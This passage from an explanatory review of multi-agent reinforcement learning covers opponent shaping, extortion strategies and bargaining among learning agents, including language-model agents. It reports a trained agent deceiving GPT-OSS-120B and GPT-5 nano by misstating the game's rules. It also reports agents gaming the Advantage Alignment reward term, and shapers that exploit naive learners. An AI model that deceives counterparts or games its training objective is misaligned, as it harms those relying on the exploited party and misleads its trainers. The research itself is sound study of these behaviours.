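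These limits still leave a hard optimisation problem, and Liu and colleagues propose three algorithms for handling it. One assumes access to a solver for such problems, which may not exist in practice. Another considers changing the learner's strategy in only one round at a time, which makes each update simple. But with two players its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8, so the counterpart's probability of cooperating can differ by no more than about 0.07 between any two histories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a reaction of that size is worth about 0.13 points to the learner in the next round, and later reactions must be weaker still. The learner gives up 1 point by cooperating, so no counterpart that meets this condition reacts strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

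The remaining algorithm allows stronger reactions. It treats the last few rounds as the state of a stochastic game, and it requires all players to have limited memory and to play every action with some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player that occasionally moves at random meets both requirements. The counterpart must also change its strategy slowly, as many learning agents do, but a trained exploiter might not.

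The paper's experiments use the one-round-at-a-time algorithm in Stag Hunt. Two players get 1 each if both hunt the stag and 0.5 each if both hunt the hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting the hare gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.1. Hunting the stag is therefore the better choice only if the other player does so with a probability of at least two thirds. Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 pairs of learners from random starting strategies, with memories of one, two or three rounds. They report that minimising this form of regret led more often to the better equilibrium, in which both hunt the stag.

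That is evidence that the method can help learners coordinate. But in Stag Hunt, a player whose partner hunts the stag does best by hunting it too, so there is no temptation to defect. Both players also used the same algorithm, so the experiments don't measure how much an exploiter could gain against it.

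## Can reinforcement learning produce agents that cooperate and resist exploitation?

In opponent shaping, an agent accounts for the fact that its counterpart is learning, and chooses its own updates or actions partly to influence what the counterpart learns. A naive learner instead treats its counterpart as a fixed part of the environment. Shaping can lead selfish agents to cooperate, but it also lets an agent exploit any counterpart that learns in a simpler way.

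### How LOLA works

LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced, was the first algorithm of this kind. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, which raises V₁ fastest if θ₂ stays put. LOLA assumes that the counterpart is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, and tries to improve the reward it will get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). To a first approximation, this gives the update

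θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)<sup>T</sup> ∇₁∇₂V₂],

where δ is LOLA's step size and η is the step size it assumes for the counterpart. The first term in the brackets is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ is how LOLA's reward would change if the counterpart's parameters changed, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how LOLA's own parameters affect the direction in which the counterpart learns. Their product pushes LOLA towards policies that teach the counterpart to do what benefits LOLA.

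A stripped-down Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability x if the counterpart has just cooperated, and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the long-run averages are

V₁ = −2 + (2 − x)q and V₂ = −2 + (2x − 1)q.

A naive agent lowers x because it treats q as fixed and rewarding cooperation reduces its own payoff. Once x falls below one half, the counterpart no longer benefits from cooperating, so it lowers q, and both end up defecting. LOLA's update for x is proportional to −q + 2η(2 − x). The second term, which the naive update lacks, is positive because a higher x leads the counterpart to learn to cooperate. With η = 0.4, LOLA raises x whenever the counterpart cooperates less than 80% of the time, and the counterpart learns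 to cooperate once x passes one half.

But LOLA doesn't fully reward cooperation. When the counterpart always cooperates, LOLA's update is zero at x = 0.75. LOLA then averages −0.75 and the counterpart −1.5, whereas mutual cooperation would give each −1.

Pairs of LOLA agents cooperate more than pairs of naive learners. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, LOLA pairs played as tit-for-tat would 81% of the time when they could calculate the gradients exactly, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When LOLA pairs had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, they did so 66% of the time. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins indiscriminately.

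These agents could read each other's parameters, which competitors are unlikely to allow. When the agents had to infer them from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins they collected fell to about 60%. Piche and colleagues also point out that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit LOLA with a "second-order" version, which assumes its counterpart uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that a second copy of LOLA earned. The test was narrow because the exploiter was another learner taking small gradient steps. They thought a broader search might well find a way to exploit LOLA, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium of the learning game.

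### Extortion

The agent with x = 0.75 is an extortioner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce an unfair share of the rewards with a simple strategy. An extortionate strategy guarantees a fixed relation between the players' long-run payoffs,

V₁ − P = χ(V₂ − P),

where P is the payoff from mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. As Murase and Baek explain it, every unit the counterpart gains brings the extortioner χ units, with χ at least 1. When χ is exactly 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat.

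In the example, the agent's rate of cooperation is always x times the counterpart's, whatever strategy the counterpart follows. The agent's gain over −2 is therefore (2 − x)/(2x − 1) times the counterpart's, or 2.5 times for x = 0.75. The counterpart can earn more only by cooperating more, which raises the agent's payoff by 2.5 times as much. A counterpart that looks for its best response will therefore cooperate in every round. Press and Dyson likewise find that the best response of an "evolutionary" player, one that simply adapts towards higher payoffs, is to give in.

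As x falls towards one half, the extortioner's payoff approaches −0.5 and the victim's approaches −2. Like the bully's victim in Chicken, the victim still gets at least its security value, so its loss by that measure is zero. Measured against the fair payoff of −1, it loses 0.5 at x = 0.75 and close to 1 near x = 0.5.

Extortion also works on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which human subjects played against computers. Extortionate computer strategies earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and the subjects knew that they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

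However, it is a poor strategy for self-play. If two fixed extortioners with x = 0.75 meet, each cooperates only three quarters as often as the other. This is possible only if neither cooperates in the long run, so both get −2.

### Two shapers in Chicken

LOLA assumes its counterpart is a naive learner, which is wrong whenever the counterpart is anything else, including another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. A second-order agent assumes a LOLA counterpart instead, but two second-order agents are also wrong about each other. *COLA* proposes learning an update rule that remains accurate when both agents use it.

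The error does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma but can do great harm in Chicken. Suppose two drivers learn by LOLA, each choosing a probability of going straight, with the Chicken payoffs used earlier. If one driver becomes more likely to go straight, the other learns to swerve more, which benefits the first. LOLA's shaping term therefore always pushes both drivers towards going straight. Two naive learners that start with equal probabilities end up going straight two thirds of the time and average 0.33 each. If they instead learn by LOLA with η above one third, both end up going straight every time and get 0.

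*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains such crashes by showing that many shaping algorithms approximate a Stackelberg strategy, which is the best strategy to commit to when the other player will respond optimally. LOLA, for example, replaces the other player's full response with a single learning step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when the players choose between always defecting, tit-for-tat and mixtures of the two, both can play their Stackelberg strategies and reach the best equilibrium. In Chicken, the Stackelberg strategy is to drive straight, so two drivers who commit to it crash. Levi and colleagues call games like Chicken "non-coincidental" because the players' Stackelberg strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium together.

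### Learning which welfare function to optimise

Their solution is for an agent to go on assuming that its counterpart will respond selfishly, but to pursue a different objective itself. It chooses the strategy x that maximises

w(x, y*(x)),

where y*(x) is the counterpart's best response to x and w is a welfare function. A pair of strategies chosen in this way is a "welfare equilibrium". If w is the agent's own reward, the result is the Stackelberg strategy again. The alternatives they consider are an egalitarian function, which is the smaller of the two rewards, and a fairness function, which penalises any difference between them.

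If both drivers in Chicken use the egalitarian function, they choose the equilibrium in which each randomises. With the payoffs used here, each again goes straight two thirds of the time and averages a payoff of 0.33. This is better than crashing, but only about half of the 0.625 they would get by taking turns.

No welfare function suits every game. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. The egalitarian function rates both concerts equally, so the players can't use it to decide which to attend, while the fairness function leads the players to the equilibrium in which they randomise. In another of Levi and colleagues' examples, the egalitarian function does better than the fairness function.

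A selfish principal can also have good reason to deploy an agent that isn't selfish. In the Tandem Game, an agent that maximises its own reward gets −30 against another selfish agent and −6.24 against an egalitarian one. An egalitarian agent gets −11.24 against a selfish agent and 0 against another egalitarian one, so it does better than the selfish agent against either counterpart.

The right welfare function depends on the counterpart as well as the game, so Levi and colleagues propose that the agent learn it by trial and error. Their method, Welfare Function Search (WelFuSe), plays many episodes, each starting with fresh strategies. In each episode, it picks a welfare function, optimises it with a shaping algorithm such as a variant of LOLA, and records the agent's own reward at the end. It becomes more likely to pick functions that have earned high rewards, but it still tries those whose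 rewards are uncertain.

In Chicken, WelFuSe soon settled on the selfish function when its counterpart was a naive learner, and it earned as much as the ordinary shaper. In self-play it switched from the selfish function to a mixture of the other two, and the crashes stopped. The published experiment tested only these two kinds of counterpart. WelFuSe scores each function by its own reward, so a counterpart that never swerved could probably train it to give way. It also needs to restart the game many times with the same counterpart, which a firm negotiating a real contract could not do.

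A simpler way of mixing objectives can lead even a selfish learner to a fair outcome. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) study a rule under which a learner tries to raise the total payoff while the players' payoffs are close, and gives more weight to closing the gap as it widens. In one set of simulations, a player who cooperated gave up 1 unit of payoff and the other player gained 2, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. About 6% of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating, but most pairs did when one of the learners used the mixed rule.

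The mixed rule does not model how the counterpart learns. If both players start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the rule tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. Because it also favors equal payoffs, it does not cooperate unconditionally. Once the rule reaches a strategy that rewards cooperation, the selfish learner finds that cooperating raises its own payoff. In games with Chicken's ranking of payoffs, one learner using the mixed rule was also usually enough to produce a fair and efficient pattern, including taking turns where that gave the highest total.

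McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules evolve, which is close to letting principals revise their choices in the learning game. Selfish learning won when learning rules changed about as fast as strategies, but the mixed rule regularly displaced it when learning rules changed more slowly, so that long-run payoffs determined which rules spread.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to shape a counterpart. It modifies the "advantage" that many reinforcement-learning methods already calculate, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average prospects in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Let A<sub>t</sub><sup>1</sup> be the agent's advantage at step t and A<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> the counterpart's. Advantage Alignment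 replaces A<sub>t</sub><sup>1</sup> with

A<sub>t</sub><sup>1</sup> + βγ (Σ<sub>k<t</sub> γ<sup>t−k</sup> A<sub>k</sub><sup>1</sup>) A<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The first term is the agent's ordinary self-interest. The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most. If they have gone well, the agent becomes more likely to take actions that help the counterpart and less likely to take those that hurt it. If they have gone badly, the signs reverse.

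Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the counterpart. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was 1 and earlier rounds don't matter, the modified value is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the agent's previous advantage was −1 instead, the modified value is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, so training strongly discourages cooperation. Over many games, these updates produce something like tit-for-tat.

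The formula follows from assuming that the counterpart learns to maximise its own reward and picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated value. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's shaping term also amounts to multiplying the two agents' advantages. They also prove that the new term leaves any Nash equilibrium unchanged. This keeps good outcomes stable, but permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term can't move two agents away from it once they have fully settled there.

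In the Coin Game, agents trained this way cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and permanent defectors couldn't exploit them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the general formula for larger groups, which adds one alignment term for each other agent. Duque and colleagues tested the method on a seven-player game in which apples stop growing back if the players eat too many of them. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a trained exploiter, their best agent from ten training runs scored 1.63, and the best alternative scored 0.94. A typical run may do worse than their best one.

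### Three dilemmas for language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. They first tested it on a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0.

In the second, called Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players know all the values, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Each player states how many of each item it wants. If their combined demands for an item exceed the supply, they split it in proportion to their demands.

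The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state their demands at the same time. The hands and demands become public before the next round, so each player can find out whether the other lied.

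In Trust-and-Split, the players do best if they report their hands honestly and let the winner of each round take all the coins. Each then averages 50 a round. If both always demand all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5. A player that always demands ten is sure to get at least five, so 27.5 is also the security value.

The models that became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning usually told the truth about their hands but then still demanded every coin. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for the maximum of every item, even items the other player valued more.

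The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The greedy agents were trained on their own reward, and the agents in the second row were trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Agent | Payoff against a copy | Payoff against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
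| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on summed rewards cooperate almost perfectly with each other but have no defence against exploitation. A principal that deployed a greedy agent against one of them would gain only 0.7 a round over deploying a copy of its opponent, but the other principal would lose 32.4. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the greedy agent earns 11.6 less than a copy would, so its principal has no reason to deploy it. The Advantage Alignment agent still ends up 1.3 below its security value, probably because it begins by offering cooperation.

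Results were similar in Split No-Comm. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 when playing copies of themselves, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a greedy player, they scored 82.0 and the greedy player scored 86.5. An unconditional cooperator scored 68.3 against a greedy player, which scored 141.7.

In each of these two games, two of the eight training runs behind these averages ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46. A principal that trains its own agent would therefore have to check which kind it got. The scores against copies also pair each agent with one from the same run, so they don't show how well two independently trained Advantage Alignment agents would perform together.

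Piche and colleagues also found that their agents partly exploit unconditional cooperators, which were trained on summed rewards. In Trust-and-Split, their agents earned 44.9 and the cooperators 37.1. The two greedy runs could account for that whole gap, but not for the one in Split No-Comm, where the agents averaged 134 and the cooperators 102.7. Low exploitability doesn't require an agent to refrain from exploiting others that never retaliate, and the Advantage Alignment formula doesn't reward it for doing so.

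### Which parts of the training mattered

Besides the alignment term, the training had two new parts. In half of the games, the agent played earlier versions of itself instead of the current one. The method also estimated how good an action was by comparing several complete games with the same hands or item values, so that luck in the deal didn't count for or against the agent. Piche and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured the average payoff in self-play over three runs.

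| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term was necessary in all three games. In Split No-Comm, the earlier versions were also necessary, and without them the agents reverted to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the matched games were necessary, probably because conversation outcomes vary so much that the agent can't otherwise tell good moves from lucky ones.

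The strength β also needed careful tuning. If it was too small, the agents became greedy. If it was too large, they learned to score well in an unintended way, by making their own past advantages negative so that the product of the two agents' advantages increased.

Prompting could not replace training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat roughly did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but similar instructions didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

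### Trying to exploit the trained agents

A greedy agent that has never played against its counterpart is a mild threat, so Piche and colleagues also froze several agents and trained new ones to earn as much as possible against them in Trust-and-Split. The first target was GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort. The much smaller Qwen model trained against it began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, and the gap in earnings kept widening.

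The trained agent exploited GPT-OSS-120B partly by misstating the rules. In one kind of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the agent held scissors. The agent claimed that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B agreed. Its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the other player was lying. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model also set to low reasoning effort, fell for the same trick in a single run, after about 150 steps.

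Both exploited models date from 2025 and were run with little reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about later models or about the same models at higher effort. They do show that a model can know the rules of rock-paper-scissors and still lose money to someone who misstates them.

In eight runs, the new agents found no way to earn more by exploiting the frozen Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate instead. This test comes closest to measuring deviation gain of all the tests of Advantage Alignment agents. However, each new agent was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary method, and a stronger one might have found a way to exploit them.

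The test also covers only the finished policy, which no longer learns. Nobody in these experiments tried to manipulate an Advantage Alignment agent while it was training. During training, the method also needs to know the other player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. This information is easy to get when one developer trains both players, but not when rivals train them. After training, the agent needs only what an ordinary player would see.

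So far the success is also limited to one family of models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, another open model, its output became malformed after about 400 steps in all three runs. All three games also have only two players, so they leave out problems such as working out which member of a group deserves punishment.

### Language models as shapers

The Advantage Alignment agents learn to reward cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied a language model that learns to shape its counterpart purely for its own benefit. They used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One was a naive learner that updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, so it trained on the total reward from a period in which its counterpart had learned several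 times. The shaper's prompt listed the latest moves and how often each outcome had occurred so far.

This approach needs neither the counterpart's parameters nor a formula for how the counterpart learns. It builds on M-FOS, an earlier method that treats the counterpart's whole learning process as a game to win.

The results below are averages per round in games played after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive counterpart |
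| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0, while mutual defection gives each player 1. The shaper therefore took nearly all of the payoff, and its counterpart ended up 0.90 below its security value. This is worse than extortion, which leaves the victim at least as well off as mutual defection would. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady while the counterpart kept cooperating, and then reduced it further. It probably profited because the counterpart, a naive learner, was slow to adjust, much as the optimizer does in Deng and colleagues' three-action game. If the counterpart had kept learning, it might eventually have defected.

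In Chicken, when one player drives straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. The shaper exploited its counterpart by driving straight early on, which taught the counterpart to swerve.

The counterpart's initial behaviour made little difference to the shaper's earnings. When Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the counterpart's starting probability of cooperating from about 25% to 75%, the shaper always earned at least 3.95 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A naive learner given a summary of past moves did not become a shaper, so the shaper's advantage came from training over several of the counterpart's updates.

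In Stag Hunt, the shaper's interests matched its counterpart's, so shaping helped both players by moving them from the safe equilibrium to the better one. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper a payoff of 6 instead of 3, the shaper taught the naive learner to cooperate. The shaper received 5.88 and the learner 2.86.

They considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs instead, but this moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its counterpart defects. A shaper rewarded only for the total has no incentive to punish defection, because one-sided cooperation still gives a higher total than mutual defection.

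These experiments used one small model, two-action games and single-word replies. They also paired every shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show how two shapers would affect each other.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reports that adaptation within an episode can also lead selfish agents to cooperate, without any special shaping algorithm.

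The experiments had small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning methods, each of which trained them on their own rewards.

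The agents learned to defect if they trained only with each other, or if they were told at the start of each episode who their counterpart was. Both changes removed the need to work out from the counterpart's behaviour how to respond to it, so this need seems to be what made cooperation possible.

According to the paper, training against many fixed strategies teaches an agent to identify its counterpart and move towards the best response within the episode. That makes it open to extortion, because the best response to an extortioner is to cooperate. When two agents that had learned to extort this kind of agent were then trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate and partly gave way within the episode. Updates to their weights strengthened this habit until both cooperated.

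Two fixed extortioners end up defecting against each other, but these agents also adapt, so each can learn that cooperating with the other earns a higher reward. LOLA puts the same pressure on a naive learner, whereas here both agents put it on each other.

This kind of cooperation depends on the same adaptability that lets one agent extort another. The agents stay adaptable because their training mix includes random fixed strategies. The researchers demonstrated extortion on agents that had trained only against fixed strategies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fully trained cooperative agents would resist a new agent trained to extort them. A principal would want to test this before deploying such an agent, and in more games than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

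## Why does willingness to compromise make an agent exploitable?

Most of the experiments described so far used games with one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, for example, cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. But a manufacturer and a supplier negotiating a deal can usually find several contracts that benefit both, and each firm prefers a different one. If one firm's agent insists on its favourite and the other's will accept any reasonable contract, the firms will sign the one the insistent agent wanted.

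Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where the principals have conflicting preferences over which one to play. Chicken is one, because each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the concert game. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
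| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose a concert. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but both get nothing if they choose different concerts, so neither can gain by betraying the other.

### Which concert is fair?

The four welfare functions introduced earlier give different results for this game. If the players can let a shared coin flip decide, the results are as follows.

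| Welfare function | Choice | Average payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | Fair coin flip | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Fair coin flip | 3, 1.5 |

The Nash function multiplies the two payoffs, which gives 4 for either concert and 4.5 for the coin flip. Kalai–Smorodinsky picks the coin flip because it gives each player 75% of the most they could get.

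Impartial welfare functions rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose efficient outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial function must assign (1, 11) the same value as (11, 1), and both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1). Player 2 therefore can't defend a demand for (1, 11) as fair. In a symmetric game, all impartial functions agree. If the concerts paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), each function would select a fair coin flip between them. But in asymmetric games, principals can train their agents on incompatible welfare functions that are each reasonable, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

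### Cross-play in social dilemmas and bargaining problems

Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms that cooperate well in social dilemmas. One, LOLA, shapes how its counterpart learns. The other, amTFT(w), is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat whose cooperative policy can maximise any chosen welfare function w. They trained some amTFT agents on the utilitarian function and others on an inequity-averse one, which is the total payoff minus a penalty for differences between the players' recent rewards.

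Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and the repeated concert game, the experiments included a new asymmetric Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them than to the other. Each disagreement coin has a colour, and only the player of that colour can take it. The players maximise their total reward by always collecting cooperation coins, but a fairer arrangement lets the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin now and then without retaliation.

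In the two social dilemmas, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, their performance fell slightly when both had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

The evidence about different welfare functions comes mainly from amTFT, because LOLA has no welfare function to set. Stastny and colleagues sorted the LOLA agents into groups by the outcomes they reached in training. In the concert game, some pairs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, so agents from different pairs often clashed. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents were close to egalitarian, and pairing agents from different groups caused little extra failure.

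The amTFT agents failed in different ways in the two games. amTFT punishes a counterpart for profitable deviations, but nobody profits from a mismatch in the concert game. An agent that preferred Bach therefore had nothing to punish and no other response, so both players kept getting 0. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the agents sometimes mistook a counterpart's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

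### Agents that can switch welfare functions

The proposed remedy, amTFT(W), gives the agent a set W of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them and picks again at random if its counterpart seems to be following a different function in the set. It punishes only behaviour that is inconsistent with every function in the set.

In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. The next table shows their cross-play scores in the asymmetric Coin Game, where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions. Rows show the functions available to one player and columns those available to the other.

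| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse agent together scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent could also use the utilitarian function, and to 0.91 when only the utilitarian agent could use both functions.

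The same two rigid functions scored 0.92 with the roles reversed, probably because the advantaged player was then willing to share and the disadvantaged player wasn't asking for anything extra. Different welfare functions cause problems mainly when each side's function favours its own principal.

These scores measure how well the pair does together, so they don't show who gave way. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent open to both functions follows whichever one a rigid counterpart insists on. In the concert game, suppose player 1's agent either insists on Bach or is flexible, and player 2's either insists on Stravinsky or is flexible. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, the long-run average payoffs are as follows.

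| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 is flexible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This learning game has the same structure as Chicken, with insisting in place of driving straight. A pair of flexible agents is not an equilibrium, because player 1's principal would gain 1 by deploying an insistent agent and player 2's would gain 0.5. If both principals deploy insistent agents, both get nothing.

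Adding welfare functions to an agent's set makes neither side worse off against a rigid counterpart, but against a flexible one it lowers player 1's payoff from 4 to 3. Stastny and colleagues' claim that it never makes either side worse off is therefore not true in general. With these payoffs, either principal still does better with a flexible agent if it expects to meet a rigid one more than a third of the time.

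### The cap on cross-play payoffs

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability affects any agent, not just amTFT(W). Let (b₁, b₂) be a pair of policies that is in equilibrium and leads to Bach, and (s₁, s₂) an equilibrium pair that leads to Stravinsky. The policies can be as elaborate as their designers like, with messages, punishments and fallback plans. Suppose each principal deploys its half of the pair it prefers, so that b₁ meets s₂. Then

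V₁(b₁, s₂) ≤ V₁(s₁, s₂) = 2,

because otherwise player 1 could gain by switching from s₁ to b₁ against s₂, and the Stravinsky pair would not be an equilibrium. Likewise,

V₂(b₁, s₂) ≤ V₂(b₁, b₂) = 1,

because otherwise player 2 could gain by switching from b₂ to s₂ against b₁. Each player therefore gets at most what it would have got by accepting the other's preferred outcome, and the cap is (2, 1).

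The published bound caps each player's payoff at the smaller of its payoffs under the two welfare functions. That cap is also (2, 1) here, but the equilibrium conditions imply it only when each player plays for the outcome it prefers. If the players use s₁ and b₂ instead, each offers the other's preferred outcome, and the same reasoning gives only the looser cap of (4, 2).

The players can then exceed (2, 1). Suppose s₁ always picks Stravinsky unless player 2 opens with Bach, and b₂ always picks Bach unless player 1 opens with Stravinsky. In those exceptional cases, the agent alternates between the concerts from then on. When s₁ and b₂ meet, both exceptions apply, so they alternate and average 3 and 1.5. If b₁ always picks Bach and s₂ always picks Stravinsky, both original pairs are still equilibria, because nobody gains by triggering the exceptions. (The published argument assumes that cross-play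 is inefficient, but these agents could waste one round in ten and still average 2.7 and 1.35.)

The cap explains why generous concessions backfire. Suppose player 1's agent goes to Bach with a willing counterpart but settles for Stravinsky if the counterpart refuses Bach. Player 2 gets 1 by going along and 2 by holding out, a deviation gain of 1. Any concession that gives a hold-out more than 1 creates a deviation gain of at least the excess over 1. If the principals would ignore gains smaller than ε, the cap rises by ε for each player.

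An unexploitable agent directly limits its counterpart's payoff, not its own principal's. Player 1 gets no more than 2 only because player 2's agent holds firm. If that agent gives in, player 1 gets 4.

Unexploitable agents can also do much worse than the cap. Stastny and colleagues prove that in many repeated games, policies that are optimal for their own welfare functions can punish each other forever. In the concert game, each player's harshest simple punishment is to keep picking its own favourite concert, so two agents punishing each other this way would both get 0 in every round.

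In principle, the players could reach the cap by both choosing Bach in a third of the rounds, both choosing Stravinsky in another third, and choosing differently in the rest. Player 1 would average (4 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2, and player 2 would average (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. The mismatched rounds keep either side from profiting by holding out. But the agents would have to agree on this schedule and punish departures from it.

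### When the trade-off matters

This argument is about disagreement over which efficient outcome to choose, so it doesn't show that all cooperation is exploitable. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, any impartial welfare function could accept mutual cooperation, which gives each player −1. If both principals aim for that outcome, as they do when both deploy tit-for-tat, the cap is also −1 each, so neither loses anything.

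The loss depends on how far apart the preferred outcomes are. If one principal wants (10, 9) and the other wants (9, 10), the cap is (9, 9), and each side loses at most 1. In the earlier contract example, if the manufacturer wants the utilitarian division and the supplier wants the egalitarian one, the cap is 4 million for the manufacturer and 2 million for the supplier. That totals 6 million, compared with 8 or 10 million if they agree on a rule.

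Being exploitable in this sense can also be fairly harmless. A flexible agent concedes only to outcomes supported by a welfare function in its set, and it punishes a bully that demands anything else. When player 1's flexible agent settles for Stravinsky, it gets 2, its full share by the egalitarian standard, so it loses nothing by that standard even though player 2 gained by holding out. A principal content with any of several fair outcomes may reasonably accept a positive deviation gain in exchange for fewer clashes.

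The published experiments cover only two bargaining problems and two welfare functions, both chosen by the researchers. The agents also knew each other's rewards. Real principals may disagree about facts as well as fairness, and a list of welfare functions won't capture disagreements about facts.

### Conceding only some of the time

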